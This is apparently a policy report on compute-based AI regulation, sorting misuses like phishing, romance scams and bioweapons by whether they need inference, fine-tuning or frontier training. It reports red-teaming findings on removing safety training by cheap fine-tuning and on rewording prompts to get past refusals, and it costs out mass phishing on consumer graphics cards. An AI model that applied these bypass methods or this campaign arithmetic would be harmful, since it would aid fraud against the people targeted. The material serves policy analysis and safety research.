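# Which AI misuse needs only a running model, and which needs fine-tuning or frontier training

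## Training, fine-tuning and running a model, and what training-compute controls cover

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI model to harm other people, for example by writing fraudulent emails, faking a voice, breaking into a network or planning a biological attack. The amount of computation required varies enormously. Much misuse needs only an existing model and a machine to run it on. Some requires someone to alter the model first. For a few harms, no existing model is good enough, and the would-be attacker has to wait for a developer to train a better one at the largest scale. These differences matter for policy because several governments have tied their rules on advanced AI to the computing power, or "compute", used to train a model. Whether such a rule affects a given misuse depends on which computation the misuse requires and who performs it.

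### How developers make a model and how people run it

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is a fixed scheme of simple arithmetic plus a very large set of numbers called weights. The weights, which start out random, determine how the network turns an input into an output. In training, the developer's software gives the network a piece of data (for a language model, a stretch of text with the next word hidden), measures how far off the network's prediction was, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over a large part of the text on the internet. The work is usually measured in operations (often abbreviated FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication.

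*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the most cited account of how computing power can be used to regulate AI. It estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. An Nvidia H100, a top data-center chip of that time, has a peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second, and the paper assumes a training run can use 30% of that. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in several laws, would take one chip more than ten thousand years. A cluster of 20,000 such chips would finish in a little over six months and draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Renting that much compute would have cost at least $100 million at early 2024 prices. Only large companies train at this scale, and at most a few tens of organizations do frontier training, which means training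 a new model at or near the largest scale of its time.

Fine-tuning continues training from finished weights, using a small amount of chosen data. After its main training run, a model only continues text, so developers fine-tune it before release to make it an assistant that follows instructions but refuses some of them. This typically takes far less compute than the main run. Anyone else who has the weights can fine-tune the model too, and one graphics card may be enough for a small model.

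Inference means running a trained model, which does not change its weights. As a rule of thumb, a language model performs about two operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs roughly 10^14 operations to write a 500-word email, which takes about a third of a second on the H100 described above. The training run of 10^26 operations uses as much compute as writing about a trillion such emails.

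In practice, memory limits small users more than speed does, because the chips must hold all the model's weights at once. Sastry and colleagues estimated that running one copy of a frontier model might take a few dozen data-center chips. Smaller models run on a laptop, and by 2023 the image generator Stable Diffusion ran, slowly, on a phone. Although one person's use can take very little compute, inference takes a great deal in total because so many people use the models. Amazon's cloud division estimated that inference made up 90% of its machine-learning workload.

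### Open-weight and closed models

The steps an outsider can perform depend on who has the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and users send requests over the internet, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes them for anyone to download.

A closed model's developer can combine several safeguards. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, keep logs and search them for patterns of abuse, and ban the accounts it catches. It can also change any of these safeguards quickly if they fail.

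Trained refusals are the only safeguard that reliably comes with a downloaded open-weight model, because they are part of the weights. A filter is a separate program that the person who downloads the model can leave out, and someone running a copy on a private computer has no account to ban and sends no logs to anyone. The refusals are also easy to remove. Sastry and colleagues describe a case in which researchers spent $200 and used a single graphics chip to fine-tune the safety training out of Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, after which it complied with the vast majority of harmful requests. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, likewise says that fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside a model, while controls that a platform applies from outside can persist. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can add such controls,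 but a customer who dislikes them can run the same model elsewhere.

Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, since nobody can recall the copies. A closed model stays closed only if its developer keeps the weights secure, because anyone who steals them can in practice use it as an open model.

### Why regulators chose compute

A developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it can be detected, withheld and measured, and because very few suppliers provide it.

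A large training cluster is easy to detect because it fills halls the size of football fields, can draw as much power as tens of thousands of American households, and requires its owner to negotiate permits and a grid connection. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of only about 140 data centers in the size class used for GPT-4 in 2023. Detection still has gaps, because owners could hide some data centers underground or inside other industrial sites, and satellite pictures don't show what a data center's chips are computing.

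Excludability means that a supplier or an authority can keep someone from using a resource. Whoever controls a chip can cut off other users, and a chip running one customer's job can't run another's at the same time. Data, algorithms and weights are harder to control because they are files that can be copied. Compute can be measured by counting chips and multiplying by their rated speed, but there is no good unit for talent. Compute also comes from few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia's share of the market for data-center graphics chips was above 90% when the paper came out.

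A gaming PC that runs a downloaded model draws about as much power as a household appliance and needs no permit. Millions of people already own one, so a supplier can no longer refuse them. A regulator could in principle count the PC's operations, but couldn't use the count to tell running a model from an evening of gaming, which uses the same chip in the same way. Gaming chips also come from a handful of designers and factories, which gives a government some control over future sales but none over the machines already in people's homes. Using that control would mean restricting a mass consumer product. Rules aimed at data-center AI chips, by contrast, can leave nearly everyone else alone, because those chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips in 2022, by Sastry and colleagues' estimate.

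### The controls and their status

The lowest general threshold now in force is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The provider can contest this with evidence about what the model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. If the classification stands, the provider has to assess and reduce the model's risks. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of expecting to cross it. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, this duty begins at the planning stage, because a company has to reserve the compute well ahead.

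The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as EUbusiness reported. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has applied since 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Ansari's survey, dated September 2026, still lists the 10^25 threshold as in force.

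European rules also cover fine-tuning, but only when it uses a very large amount of compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider, with its own duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot know the original figure and the model is classed as posing systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations. The $200 fine-tuning of Llama 2 used many orders of magnitude less compute than that.

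Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, set the first US training-compute threshold. It required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, out of concern that these specialized models might help in designing biological weapons. The order also called for reports on very large computing clusters and identity checks on foreign customers who rent enough cloud compute for a training run above the threshold. President Trump revoked the order, including the lower threshold for biological models, in January 2025.

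State law has partly filled the gap. California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report before deploying it and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. The law also protects whistleblowers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation.

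California's frontier AI law does not set a safety standard that a model must meet before release, as Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, but that may change. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on measures including mandatory independent verification and kill switches, and on 18 November the state released next steps on mandatory standards (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The threshold is also under review. The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

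New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act closer to California's law, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It uses the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million tier as California's law and imposes similar publication duties. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

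New York goes further on registration, barring large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). Registration has already opened, and in November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also passed a frontier law, the third state to do so according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It is uncertain how long these laws will stand, because in December 2025 President Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

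Both state laws also limit the harms they address to "catastrophic risk". The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) page defines this as death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Ten thousand frauds of $200,000 each would total $2 billion but fall outside the definition because each is a separate incident. New York also excludes risk from information already publicly accessible in similar form.

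Chip export controls instead restrict who can obtain the hardware, and they place no requirements on a developer who already has it. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to Chinese organizations of the chips most relevant to AI and of advanced chipmaking equipment. It updated the rules a year later and has revised them again since. The 2023 version, as Sastry and colleagues describe it, targeted data-center chips and exempted consumer ones such as gaming cards. Buyers have responded by smuggling chips, stockpiling them and renting them in the cloud. Data-center chips can run models as well as train them, so these controls also limit large-scale inference, which no training threshold does.

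### Inference and small-scale hardware

None of the thresholds counts the compute used for inference. Ansari compares the European act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code and finds no obligation in any of them that applies to running a model. The 10^26 threshold in New York's statute likewise counts only the compute used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

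Training compute determines which models the laws cover, but the duties extend beyond training. Once a model has crossed the threshold, a large developer in New York must review its risks before deploying it, and so has to consider what users might do. The developer must also manage the risks of using the model internally (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026). The user who runs the model has no duty under the law, and no one has a duty if the model's training stayed below the threshold, however many copies are running. Ansari adds that a developer can gain capability at inference by letting a model reason for longer or sample many answers, and suggests that a task that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might then take 10^24. Those numbers are illustrative, but the loophole exists because the laws count training compute.

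Advocates of compute governance recognized most of this early. Sastry and colleagues conceded in 2024 that their measures could not reliably "reach" the hardware needed to create or run a few copies of a low-compute model, and that such models would need other policies. They advised governments to exclude consumer-scale compute from the controls altogether, because ordinary computing touches nearly every part of private life. Monitoring it would intrude on almost everyone and give a great deal of power to whoever did the monitoring. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues repeat this advice in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the same work by four of its authors. They also acknowledge that several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and that readers might reasonably suspect a bias toward developers' interests. There is little reason to suspect that bias here,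 since a rule that exempts gaming PCs and covers the largest clusters burdens companies like OpenAI most.

The same paper uses this weakness to argue for acting early. Because a single copy of a model runs on so little hardware, and because people can share or steal weights, nobody can reliably find every place where a dangerous model is in use. The paper concludes that, for the most severe risks, rules on deployment will not suffice and governments must also regulate development, while it still requires a building full of chips. The argument is strong for models that do not exist yet, but controls on training cannot stop people from running a model whose weights are already on thousands of private disks.

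## How to decide which computation a misuse needs

A control on training can stop someone only if that person still needs some training done. The class of a misuse therefore depends on the least demanding computation that a given person, at a given date, must still perform to carry it out. If a model the person can already run is good enough, the misuse is inference-only. If the available models become good enough only after someone adjusts their weights, it needs fine-tuning. If even fine-tuning would not make them good enough, it needs frontier training, which in practice means waiting for a developer to train a better model.

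"Demanding" here refers to the resources and skill a person needs. Someone who fine-tunes a model still has to run it afterwards, so they need everything an ordinary user needs, plus training data, some skill and a way to change the weights. Someone who trains a frontier model also needs a very large data center.

The rule uses the least demanding computation that is enough for the misuse, because offenders sometimes do more than they need to. A fraudster might fine-tune a model on old scam letters when the unmodified model would have written equally good ones. Blocking the fine-tuning would not prevent the fraud, so the fraud counts as inference-only.

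The rule also requires a standard of success. Almost any language model can write a clumsy scam email, but a campaign that fools one recipient in twenty may belong to a different class than a campaign that fools one in a thousand. People who disagree about whether phishing "needs" a frontier model may have different success rates in mind.

### Why the class depends on the person and the date

The same misuse can need different computation depending on who attempts it and when, so it makes little sense to call one a "frontier-training threat" without specifying both. Suppose only one model, a closed one, can find exploitable flaws in a certain kind of server software. An engineer at the company that built it who can run it without filters needs only inference. A subscriber whose requests it refuses has to wait for another model. A year later, someone releases an equally capable open-weight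 model that also refuses, so the subscriber needs a little fine-tuning. Once someone publishes a copy with the refusals removed, the subscriber needs only inference.

Most of this movement is toward inference, because nobody can recall published weights. It can also go the other way, when the developer of a closed model repairs a failing safeguard or when defenders raise the standard an attack must meet to succeed. For example, if a bank stops accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, existing voice-cloning models become useless against it.

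### Counting the operations

Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight per token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six. Two are used to make the prediction, two to carry the error back from each layer to the previous one, and two to work out how to change each weight. In some models, called mixtures of experts, only part of the network works on any one token, so only the active weights count.

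Take a person who wants a million emails, each tailored to its recipient, from an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, all of them active. Assume 2,300 tokens per email: 2,000 for the instructions and notes about the recipient, which the model reads, and 300 for the email it writes. Reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one. The campaign therefore needs

2 × (3.2 × 10^10 weights) × (2,300 tokens) × (10^6 emails) ≈ 1.5 × 10^20 operations.

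Now suppose the person first fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens, enough for about 33,000 sample emails of that length. This needs

6 × (3.2 × 10^10 weights) × (10^7 tokens) ≈ 2 × 10^18 operations.

| Computation | Operations | Compared with the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 2 × 10^18 | about 1/5,000,000 |
| Writing a million tailored emails | 1.5 × 10^20 | about 1/68,000 |
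| Training run at the EU threshold | 10^25 | 1 |
| Training run at the California and New York threshold | 10^26 | 10 |

The fine-tuning uses little more than 1% as much compute as the campaign. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as running the model on one, whatever the model's size. Ten million training tokens therefore take as much compute as 30 million tokens of use, which the campaign exceeds after about 13,000 emails. Even if the fine-tuning failed and the person repeated it ten times, it would still use less compute than the campaign.

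The amount of compute therefore can't distinguish inference from fine-tuning. They differ because fine-tuning requires access to the weights (or to a service that will change them), suitable data, and the skill to use both. A rule based on the number of operations would rank the mass mailing above the step that altered the model.

Frontier training takes far more compute. The person would have to run 68,000 such campaigns, totaling 68 billion emails, to use as much compute as one training run at the European threshold. The threshold in the European rule on modified models is almost as hard to reach. To meet the rule's fallback figure of a third of 10^25 operations, the person would have to fine-tune this model on about 17 trillion tokens.

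### Hardware, price and time

The first obstacle for a home user is memory. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, so a model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the company's top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes. The usual solution is quantization, storing each weight less precisely. At four bits per weight, the model shrinks to 16 gigabytes and fits on the card, with room for the working data.

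Compressing a model by quantization lowers its quality slightly. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Knoop and Holtmann (2026) compared compressed and uncompressed versions of several open-weight models. On a standard test of general knowledge, four-bit compression lowered the score of Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion weights, from 77.3% to 75.1%. The score of Gemma3-12B, a somewhat larger model from Google, fell from 62.0% to 58.0%.

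The same paper includes speed measurements under conditions close to the email campaign, with prompts averaging 2,048 tokens, answers of up to 512 tokens and 64 requests running at once. One RTX 5090 running Qwen3-8B generated 1,683 tokens a second. At that rate it would generate a million 300-token emails in about two days. That estimate is slightly low because the campaign requires processing more prompt text for each word generated than the test did, but even if every email took as long as a full 512-token answer, the job would take three and a half days. The card's electricity would cost $2 to $3.50 at the 12 cents per kilowatt-hour that Knoop and Holtmann assumed, and the rest of the computer would add perhaps 20% to 40%.

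A cheaper card, the RTX 5070 Ti, ran at 1,044 tokens a second and would need three to six days. Each request waited nearly 12 seconds for the first word, which is too slow for a chatbot but doesn't matter to someone preparing a mailing.

An eight-billion-weight model is much smaller than the one in the calculation above. The closest in size that Knoop and Holtmann tested, Gemma3-27B, wrote 112 tokens a second on one RTX 5090 with prompts about four times as long as the campaign's, and 631 on two cards with prompts about an eighth as long. At those speeds the emails would take a month on one card or five and a half days on two. With prompts as long as the campaign's, one card would probably take less than a month and two cards more than five and a half days, because longer prompts slow the cards down.

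These speeds depend on handling many requests at once. To produce a token, the chip has to fetch every active weight from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. One fetch can serve 100 simultaneous requests. *Silicon Showdown* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026) reports 151 tokens a second from Qwen3-8B on an RTX 5090 with one request at a time. Knoop and Holtmann got almost 6,900 from the same model and card with 128 short requests running together. Published single-user speeds can therefore understate by a factor of 40 or more what one card can do for a mass campaign.

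Memory limits the use of larger models. At four bits, a model with 70 billion weights needs about 35 gigabytes, slightly more than the RTX 5090 has. When Javat and Kazakov moved a quarter of such a model into the computer's ordinary memory, speed fell to 2.3 tokens a second. Compressing the weights to about three bits let the whole model fit on the card and raised the speed to 46.5 tokens a second, but lowered quality somewhat. An Apple desktop with 96 gigabytes of shared memory ran the four-bit version at 13 tokens a second. It also ran an 80-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, which uses only three billion weights per token, at 49 tokens a second. Someone willing to wait for output can therefore run a fairly large model at home, though not a frontier model.

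Hardware has become much more expensive this year. Bendle (2026) blamed rising memory costs and a lack of sale discounts in *GPU prices keep surging in 2026*. Graphics card prices overall rose 35% in three months (TechSpot, *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control*, 2026). By mid-November, the cheapest RTX 5090 at the retailer Newegg cost $6,599, more than three times the list price (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*). An ordinary buyer can still afford an RTX 5070 Ti, since an Asus Prime model was on offer for $1,199 in late November (Kampman, *Grab this $1199 Asus Prime RTX 5070 Ti*, 2026).

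These prices probably don't deter many wrongdoers. Plenty of people already own a suitable card, and others can rent one. Knoop and Holtmann ran every test on consumer cards rented through an online marketplace. For a single campaign, a cheap closed model costs even less. They consider OpenAI's GPT-5 nano comparable to the small open-weight models, and at the January 2026 prices they list, using it to read 2 billion tokens and write 300 million would cost $220. A fraudster who wanted only to save money would use the closed model, but running a model at home avoids filters, logs and account bans.

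Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could still use compute to detect the actors with the largest inference capacity, but a campaign that runs on one gaming graphics card would not show up.

### Hard cases

If someone steals a frontier model's weights, the misuses that the model makes possible need only inference for the thief, and for anyone who receives a copy and has enough hardware. The theft may be extremely difficult, but it doesn't count under the rule because it isn't inference, fine-tuning or training. Sastry and colleagues think the likely thieves are criminal enterprises or hostile states, which are hard to monitor and have less to fear from legal penalties. Such groups are also more likely than a lone fraudster to have the data-center chips that a frontier model needs.

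Some developers of closed models offer fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads examples, the developer's computers adjust a copy of the model, and the customer uses the result without receiving the weights. A misuse that depends on this service needs fine-tuning, because the weights have to change, even if the customer's own computers don't change them. For enforcement, though, it resembles ordinary use of a closed model, because the developer can inspect the examples, test the altered model and close the account. The developer can't do any of this when someone fine-tunes a downloaded model at home.

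Once somebody has fine-tuned a model, other people need only inference to use it. Often the person who did the fine-tuning has to share only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the main model behaves. Knoop and Holtmann switched among three adapters on one card from request to request and found almost no loss of speed. If one skilled person publishes an adapter for a harmful purpose, thousands of unskilled people can use it without fine-tuning anything themselves.

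Agent software is harder to classify. It lets a model that otherwise only writes text search the web, run programs and remember earlier steps. It doesn't change the weights, so a misuse that needs only a model and agent software is inference-only. The software can greatly affect what a model can do, as Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026) found in *Personal AI, On Personal Devices* with ordinary assistant tasks such as research, coding and scheduling. When they replaced Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.6 with the small open-weight Qwen3.5-9B but kept the same agent software, accuracy fell by 25 to 39 percentage points. Better prompts recovered only about five points.

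They then had a frontier model study the failures and propose changes to the prompts, tools, memory and settings together, and kept only the changes that passed a check on separate examples. The resulting local systems came within 3.2 points of the best closed model on average across eight benchmarks. Some of the changes also retrained the local model, so part of the gain is due to fine-tuning, and none of the tasks were crimes. Still, if software alone can produce even part of such a gain, a misuse can come to need only a running model without anyone doing more training, and a training threshold would not detect the change.

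A capability may also exist only in a closed model whose safeguards work. Even a person with an account cannot use the model for the misuse, because the safeguards block it. If no open-weight model can do the job, even after fine-tuning, the misuse still needs frontier training for that person. But if someone finds a prompt that reliably gets past the safeguards, the misuse immediately becomes inference-only for everyone who learns that prompt, with no change in their computing power.

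Training a small model from scratch fits none of the three classes. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes training a small language model this way on RTX 5090 cards for less than $5,090. By the paper's estimate, these cards gave about 2.7 times as much computation per dollar as the H200, an Nvidia data-center chip. Such training isn't fine-tuning, because there is no earlier model to adjust, and at that price it isn't frontier training either. For judging training-compute controls, it belongs with fine-tuning, because both use far less computation than any threshold in force. Small-scale training from scratch matters mainly for specialized models, such as those trained on biological sequences, which can be dangerous even when small.

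### Counting by the act and counting by the source

One objection to calling any misuse "inference-only" is that someone must first train the model. The fraudster would have nothing to run if the developer had never trained it, or if a government had made the developer keep the weights closed. On this view, the million emails took 1.5 × 10^20 operations plus a training run, and leaving out the training run makes controls on training look weaker than they are.

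The objection is correct about causes, and keeping two separate counts deals with it. The count by act assigns a harm to the computation the wrongdoer performed, which is inference for the email campaign, while the count by source assigns it to the training run that first made the capability available.

Sastry and colleagues rely on the second way of thinking when they argue for regulating development. They argue that finding every running copy of a model is difficult, and that the damage a model does may be out of proportion to the scale on which anyone runs it. A model needs to design a new pathogen only once, because people can then share the design without the model. A computer virus designed by a model can also spread without it. Watching for large deployments would miss both. Sastry and colleagues compare controlling training compute to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which restricts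 the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

For policy, the difference is mostly one of timing. Counting by the act shows that a training control adopted today would not stop a person who already has a good enough model. Counting by the source gives an upper limit on what a control adopted before the training run might have prevented. The control could have prevented that much only if it had changed what the developer did and no other developer had supplied an equivalent model.

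The control would also have had to cover the training run, which is doubtful for models that fit on a gaming card. By the six-operations rule, a model with 32 billion weights reaches the European threshold only after training on about 52 trillion tokens, and a model with eight billion weights only after about 208 trillion. So even if every harm from a small model is attributed to the training that produced the model, much of that harm may come from runs that no current threshold covers.

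"First made the capability available" is also ambiguous. Often a closed frontier model has a capability first and a small downloadable model acquires it later, sometimes by training on the closed model's output. For someone whose requests the closed model refuses, the downloadable model is the first to make the capability available. Someone who thinks the downloadable model could not have existed without the closed one will instead trace the harm to the closed model's training run, which probably did cross a threshold.

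### A provisional placement of the threats

The table below counts each act of misuse separately. The placements are for a person with ordinary computer skills, a gaming PC and a paid account with a closed model in December 2026. They are provisional because they depend on how well current models and safeguards perform in each case.

| Misuse | Least demanding computation still needed | What would change the placement |
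|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Inference | A standard of success that only the strongest closed models can meet |
| Fraud with a cloned voice or face | Inference | Fine-tuning, if existing tools cannot copy the target from a short sample |
| Influence operations | Inference | Fine-tuning, if the accounts must pass as members of a particular community |
| Harassment with fake sexual images | Inference, using a model that someone else has adapted | Fine-tuning, if no adapted model is in circulation |
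| Common malware | Inference | Fine-tuning, if every capable open-weight model refuses and nobody has published an altered copy |
| Intrusion into well-defended networks | Frontier training, while only closed models with working safeguards can do it | Inference, for insiders, for thieves of the weights and for anyone who gets past the safeguards |
| Biological weapons, help with published knowledge | Inference | Fine-tuning, if the open-weight models that know enough refuse to help |
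| Biological weapons, help beyond what open-weight models now give | Fine-tuning or frontier training | Evidence on whether extra biological data can make an existing model good enough |

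## Phishing, fraud, influence operations and harassment

Phishing, fraud, influence operations and harassment involve tasks that models also do for honest users, such as looking someone up, writing to them, translating, editing a photo and keeping a chat going. A developer that wants its model to write good sales emails and hold a friendly conversation can hardly avoid making it good at phishing emails and romance scams. Existing models, often including fairly small ones, are therefore good enough for most of this misuse.

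Evidence that a model is capable doesn't show how much harm the model adds. A fraudster who already writes well but can't get stolen money out of a bank gains little from better-written messages. The evidence on uplift (how much more harm a person can do with the model than without it) is much more mixed than the evidence on capability.

### Phishing

A phishing message tricks the recipient into opening a link or file, or into giving away a password. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person, and until recently each target took the attacker some time. A model can now search the web for information about the target, summarize the results in a profile, write the email and answer any reply. The attacker still has to get the email past the spam filter and use whatever the victim gives away.

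Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested AI spear phishing on 101 people, recruited mostly around universities, who thought they had signed up for targeted marketing emails. The team did no fine-tuning. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o looked up each target, usually stopping after two to five sources, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an email from the profile. The share of recipients who clicked the link was 54% for these emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 56% for AI emails that a person had improved, and 12% for an ordinary spam email. The models never refused to do the research, and simple rewording got past their refusals to write the emails.

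Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the AI emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 73%. The human experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person, so the AI matched a good mass email by experts, which is easier than matching an expert who researches each target. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same click rates.

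Two of the same researchers, Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California, and 12 people (11%) clicked. The experiment did not include human-written emails for comparison, so it does not measure uplift. The researchers also tested safeguards by sending 40 requests for scam messages to each of six leading models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the least likely to help, while each of the other four complied at least 70% of the time with at least one style of request. In response to a prompt that openly gave the goal as scamming people for money, Meta's assistant wrote one of the emails that the volunteers received.

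In the largest test of personalized AI phishing so far, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to the 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training. They started with only the email addresses, and web searches found some information about the owners of about half of them. Small open-weight models extracted the relevant text from the first five results, wrote a profile, chose one of several invented senders and composed the email.

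| Type of email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalized by a human expert | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the first row, as a share of emails sent.) Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalization almost triples the click rate. Some of that gap is probably due to differences between the recipients, because only people with information online got the personalized emails, while most of the generic ones went to people without any. In small control groups of people with information online, generic emails had click rates between 3.3% and 7.6%, so personalization may come closer to doubling the click rate among comparable recipients.

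The university had warned everyone that a phishing exercise was coming, and the attackers used weaker models than they could have. Both would tend to make the phishing less successful. But the university had also told its spam filter to let the sender through. That may not have mattered much, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

The models had between 3 and 14 billion weights. At four bits per weight, the largest takes up about 7 gigabytes, so it fits easily on a gaming card. Producing 4,010 emails took about 50 hours on one data-center graphics card and cost roughly $120, or 3 cents per email. The team fine-tuned the email-writing model because small models had trouble with the format, but the training emails came from an unmodified GPT-4o. Since an unmodified model could already write the emails, phishing remains inference-only under the rule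 above.

The human expert, who spent five minutes on research and two minutes on writing per target, still did more than twice as well as the AI. This is the best sign in the phishing literature that a stronger model could increase harm. Czybik and colleagues found that people with the most information online were the least likely to click on the AI's emails, apparently because the small models paraphrased away the specific details in their profiles. In a small trial, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than the local models.

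More detail may not help much, though. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had 180 American workers rate emails that GPT-4o wrote using four levels of information about each worker, from the name of their workplace up to a coworker and a shared project. Each added level raised an email's convincingness rating by 2.4 points out of 100 and the odds that a person said they would click by 28%. Correct details about someone's job made an email more believable, while wrong or vague ones made it less so. The participants knew that every email was fake, so the study measured their opinions of the emails and not actual clicks.

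In other comparisons, AI and human writers did about equally well. In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), a pilot with 25 targets, participants said they would click on 28.0% of GPT-4's text messages and 21.3% of the human-written ones, a difference that could be due to chance. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared AI-written and human-written emails that seemed to come from inside the organization, using about 9,000 university employees as targets. According to Czybik and colleagues, the two kinds of email were about equally effective.

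Clicking a link in a phishing email also doesn't necessarily lead to a loss. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) analyzes 192,840 simulated phishing emails that an American-style awareness program sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020, before today's language models existed.

In such a program, the employer sends its own staff fake phishing emails and shows a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Staff clicked on about 12.5% of the emails, and where the fake page asked for a password, about 3% of recipients entered one. Click rates from different workplaces aren't strictly comparable, but rates around 10% predate AI.

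The generic AI email alone got 65 clicks at one university, so an attacker who needs only one compromised account probably doesn't need personalization. This weakens Czybik and colleagues' argument that personalization is dangerous because a single account is often enough to get into an organization. Personalization matters more to someone who has to fool a particular person, such as the employee who approves payments. Varying the emails also helps attackers because, as Heiding and Lermen point out, filters that look for known scam texts can't recognize a new one.

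Many criminals don't seem to personalize their spear-phishing emails much, even though doing so with AI costs 3 cents an email. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares AI emails written from public social media data with 3,937 real spear-phishing emails from an industry blocklist. AI judges gave the real ones 8.6% for personalization and the AI ones between 75% and 92%. The gap is large, although the best real emails are probably missing because a blocklist only collects emails that somebody recognized as phishing.

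### Romance scams and other fraud

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger chats with the victim for weeks, wins their trust and then steers them to a fake cryptocurrency platform. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in such operations, many of them trafficking victims. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and chatted with them, mostly from scripts. From late 2024 on, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said their operation used ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to make drafts sound upper-class, translate messages into languages they didn't speak, and suggest replies based on the chat history. Operations also routinely used a face-swapping tool for short video calls.

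To see whether a model could do the chatting alone, the team had 22 volunteers text with two partners for a week, without telling them that one was an AI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote most of the AI partner's messages. Software broke them into short bursts, added typos and delays, and kept summaries of earlier days. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI, and one called its company "almost addictive".

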